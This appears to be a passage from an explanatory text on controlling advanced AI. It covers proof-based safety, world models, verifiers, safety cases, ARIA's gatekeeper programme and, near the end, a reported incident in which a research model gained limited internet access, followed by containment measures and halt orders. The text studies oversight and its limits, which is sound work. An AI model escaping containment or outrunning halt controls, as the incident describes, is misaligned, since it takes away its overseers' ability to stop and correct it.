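In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to control AI that is much more intelligent than people. Such a system might find weaknesses that no human tester would think of, as the adversary did with KataGo, but it cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

Their plan depends on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. People could let an untrusted AI search for the proof and check it with a short program they trust. They also wouldn't have to verify a huge neural network, because an AI could learn a skill, rewrite it as ordinary code, and supply a proof that the code meets its requirements. People would then run the code instead of the network. The networks that language models wrote for Gross are a small example of this approach, with a model checker in place of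 a written proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

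The robot's 10% ceiling has small versions of the same three parts: the MDP, the rule against falling, and the recursion for the highest failure probability. The framework allows weaker and stronger versions of each part and does not require certainty.

Sceptics doubt the first two parts more than the third. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that only measurement can show how well those symbols describe the world. The dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, act through human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail. The specification is also difficult, because nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" as a formula.

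The bound Te is useful over long periods only if the model is extremely accurate. An agent that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. For the bound to limit the error in its yearly failure probability to one percentage point, the model's transition probabilities would have to be right to within about 3 in 10 billion, and nobody can measure a hospital or a city that precisely.

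Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact. It can allow a range of probabilities, and the proof then holds if the true probability is within that range. If engineers had allowed for a chance of falling from the ledge of up to 20%, they would have calculated a ceiling of 20%, and the true risk would not have exceeded it, even though they had misjudged the ledge. The world model also needs to cover only the effects that matter for one task. For example, a proof that a program cannot send data out of a sealed computer doesn't require a model of society.

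These replies work well for narrow tasks. For broad ones, the range has to include so many possibilities that the worst case may be almost certain failure, as it was for Baheri and Wei's grid before they restricted the agent's moves. Widening the range also doesn't help with outcomes nobody thought to include. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can divide the dangerous uses of AI into tasks narrow enough to model. This seems plausible for an electricity grid or a sealed test environment, but much less so for an assistant that advises millions of people, where the harm may depend on what they do with the advice.

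Another reply is that AI will do much of the work of writing models and proofs. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs that a computer can check, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that proofs would become easy to produce. This progress helps less with the sceptics' main objection, because although an AI can write a detailed model of a hospital, somebody still has to find out by observation and testing whether the hospital behaves like the model.

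The main public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 framework, designed it. The programme aims to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that builds world models and proofs with help from human experts and allows another AI's actions only when they meet the specification. It funds both mathematical languages for writing the models and trial applications in fields such as energy and healthcare.

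By the end of 2025, its results were mostly theory, prototype software and early application studies. It had not demonstrated a complete gatekeeper on working national infrastructure. The dispute remains open because the sceptics never thought the theory was impossible.

### Combining both in a safety case

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways have long had to combine proofs, tests and judgement. They often do so in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. They divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

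Suppose an operator claims that a robot behind a filter that forbids the ledge falls in less than 5% of its runs. The case could rest on three smaller claims:

1. While the model's assumptions hold and the filter is working, the robot falls with probability at most 2.0%. The evidence is a proof.
2. The assumptions fail in at most 1% of runs. The evidence is 300 observed runs in which inspectors found no ice, broken sensor or other departure from the model, which gives 95% confidence.
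3. The filter stops working in at most 0.5% of runs. The evidence is another 600 runs without a fault, also at 95% confidence.

If the robot falls, either it fell with everything in order or something was out of order. The total chance of a fall is therefore at most 3.5%, with at least 90% confidence that both test results are correct. A better proof could not bring this limit below 1.5%, because the tests contribute that much. If the operator wanted a total of 2.1% with the same proof, the two test-based claims could contribute only 0.1% between them, which would require several thousand clean runs for each.

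*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers could make for the safety of an advanced AI system. They could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The theorems about filters and worst-case policies best fit the argument from controls, which requires no favorable assumptions about the agent. Claims about inability or trustworthiness depend mainly on testing, including adversarial testing like that used on KataGo.

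A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Those who prepared it had largely assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because of its good average record over decades of flying, even though the safety case was meant to question that record.

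OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

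These measures support an argument from controls, and the evidence for them comes mostly from engineering and tests. Each suggests a claim that a reviewer could examine separately. For example, the 35-second limit restricts what a model can do after someone orders a halt, but not how long it can act before anyone notices a problem. A safety case would need separate evidence about that delay.
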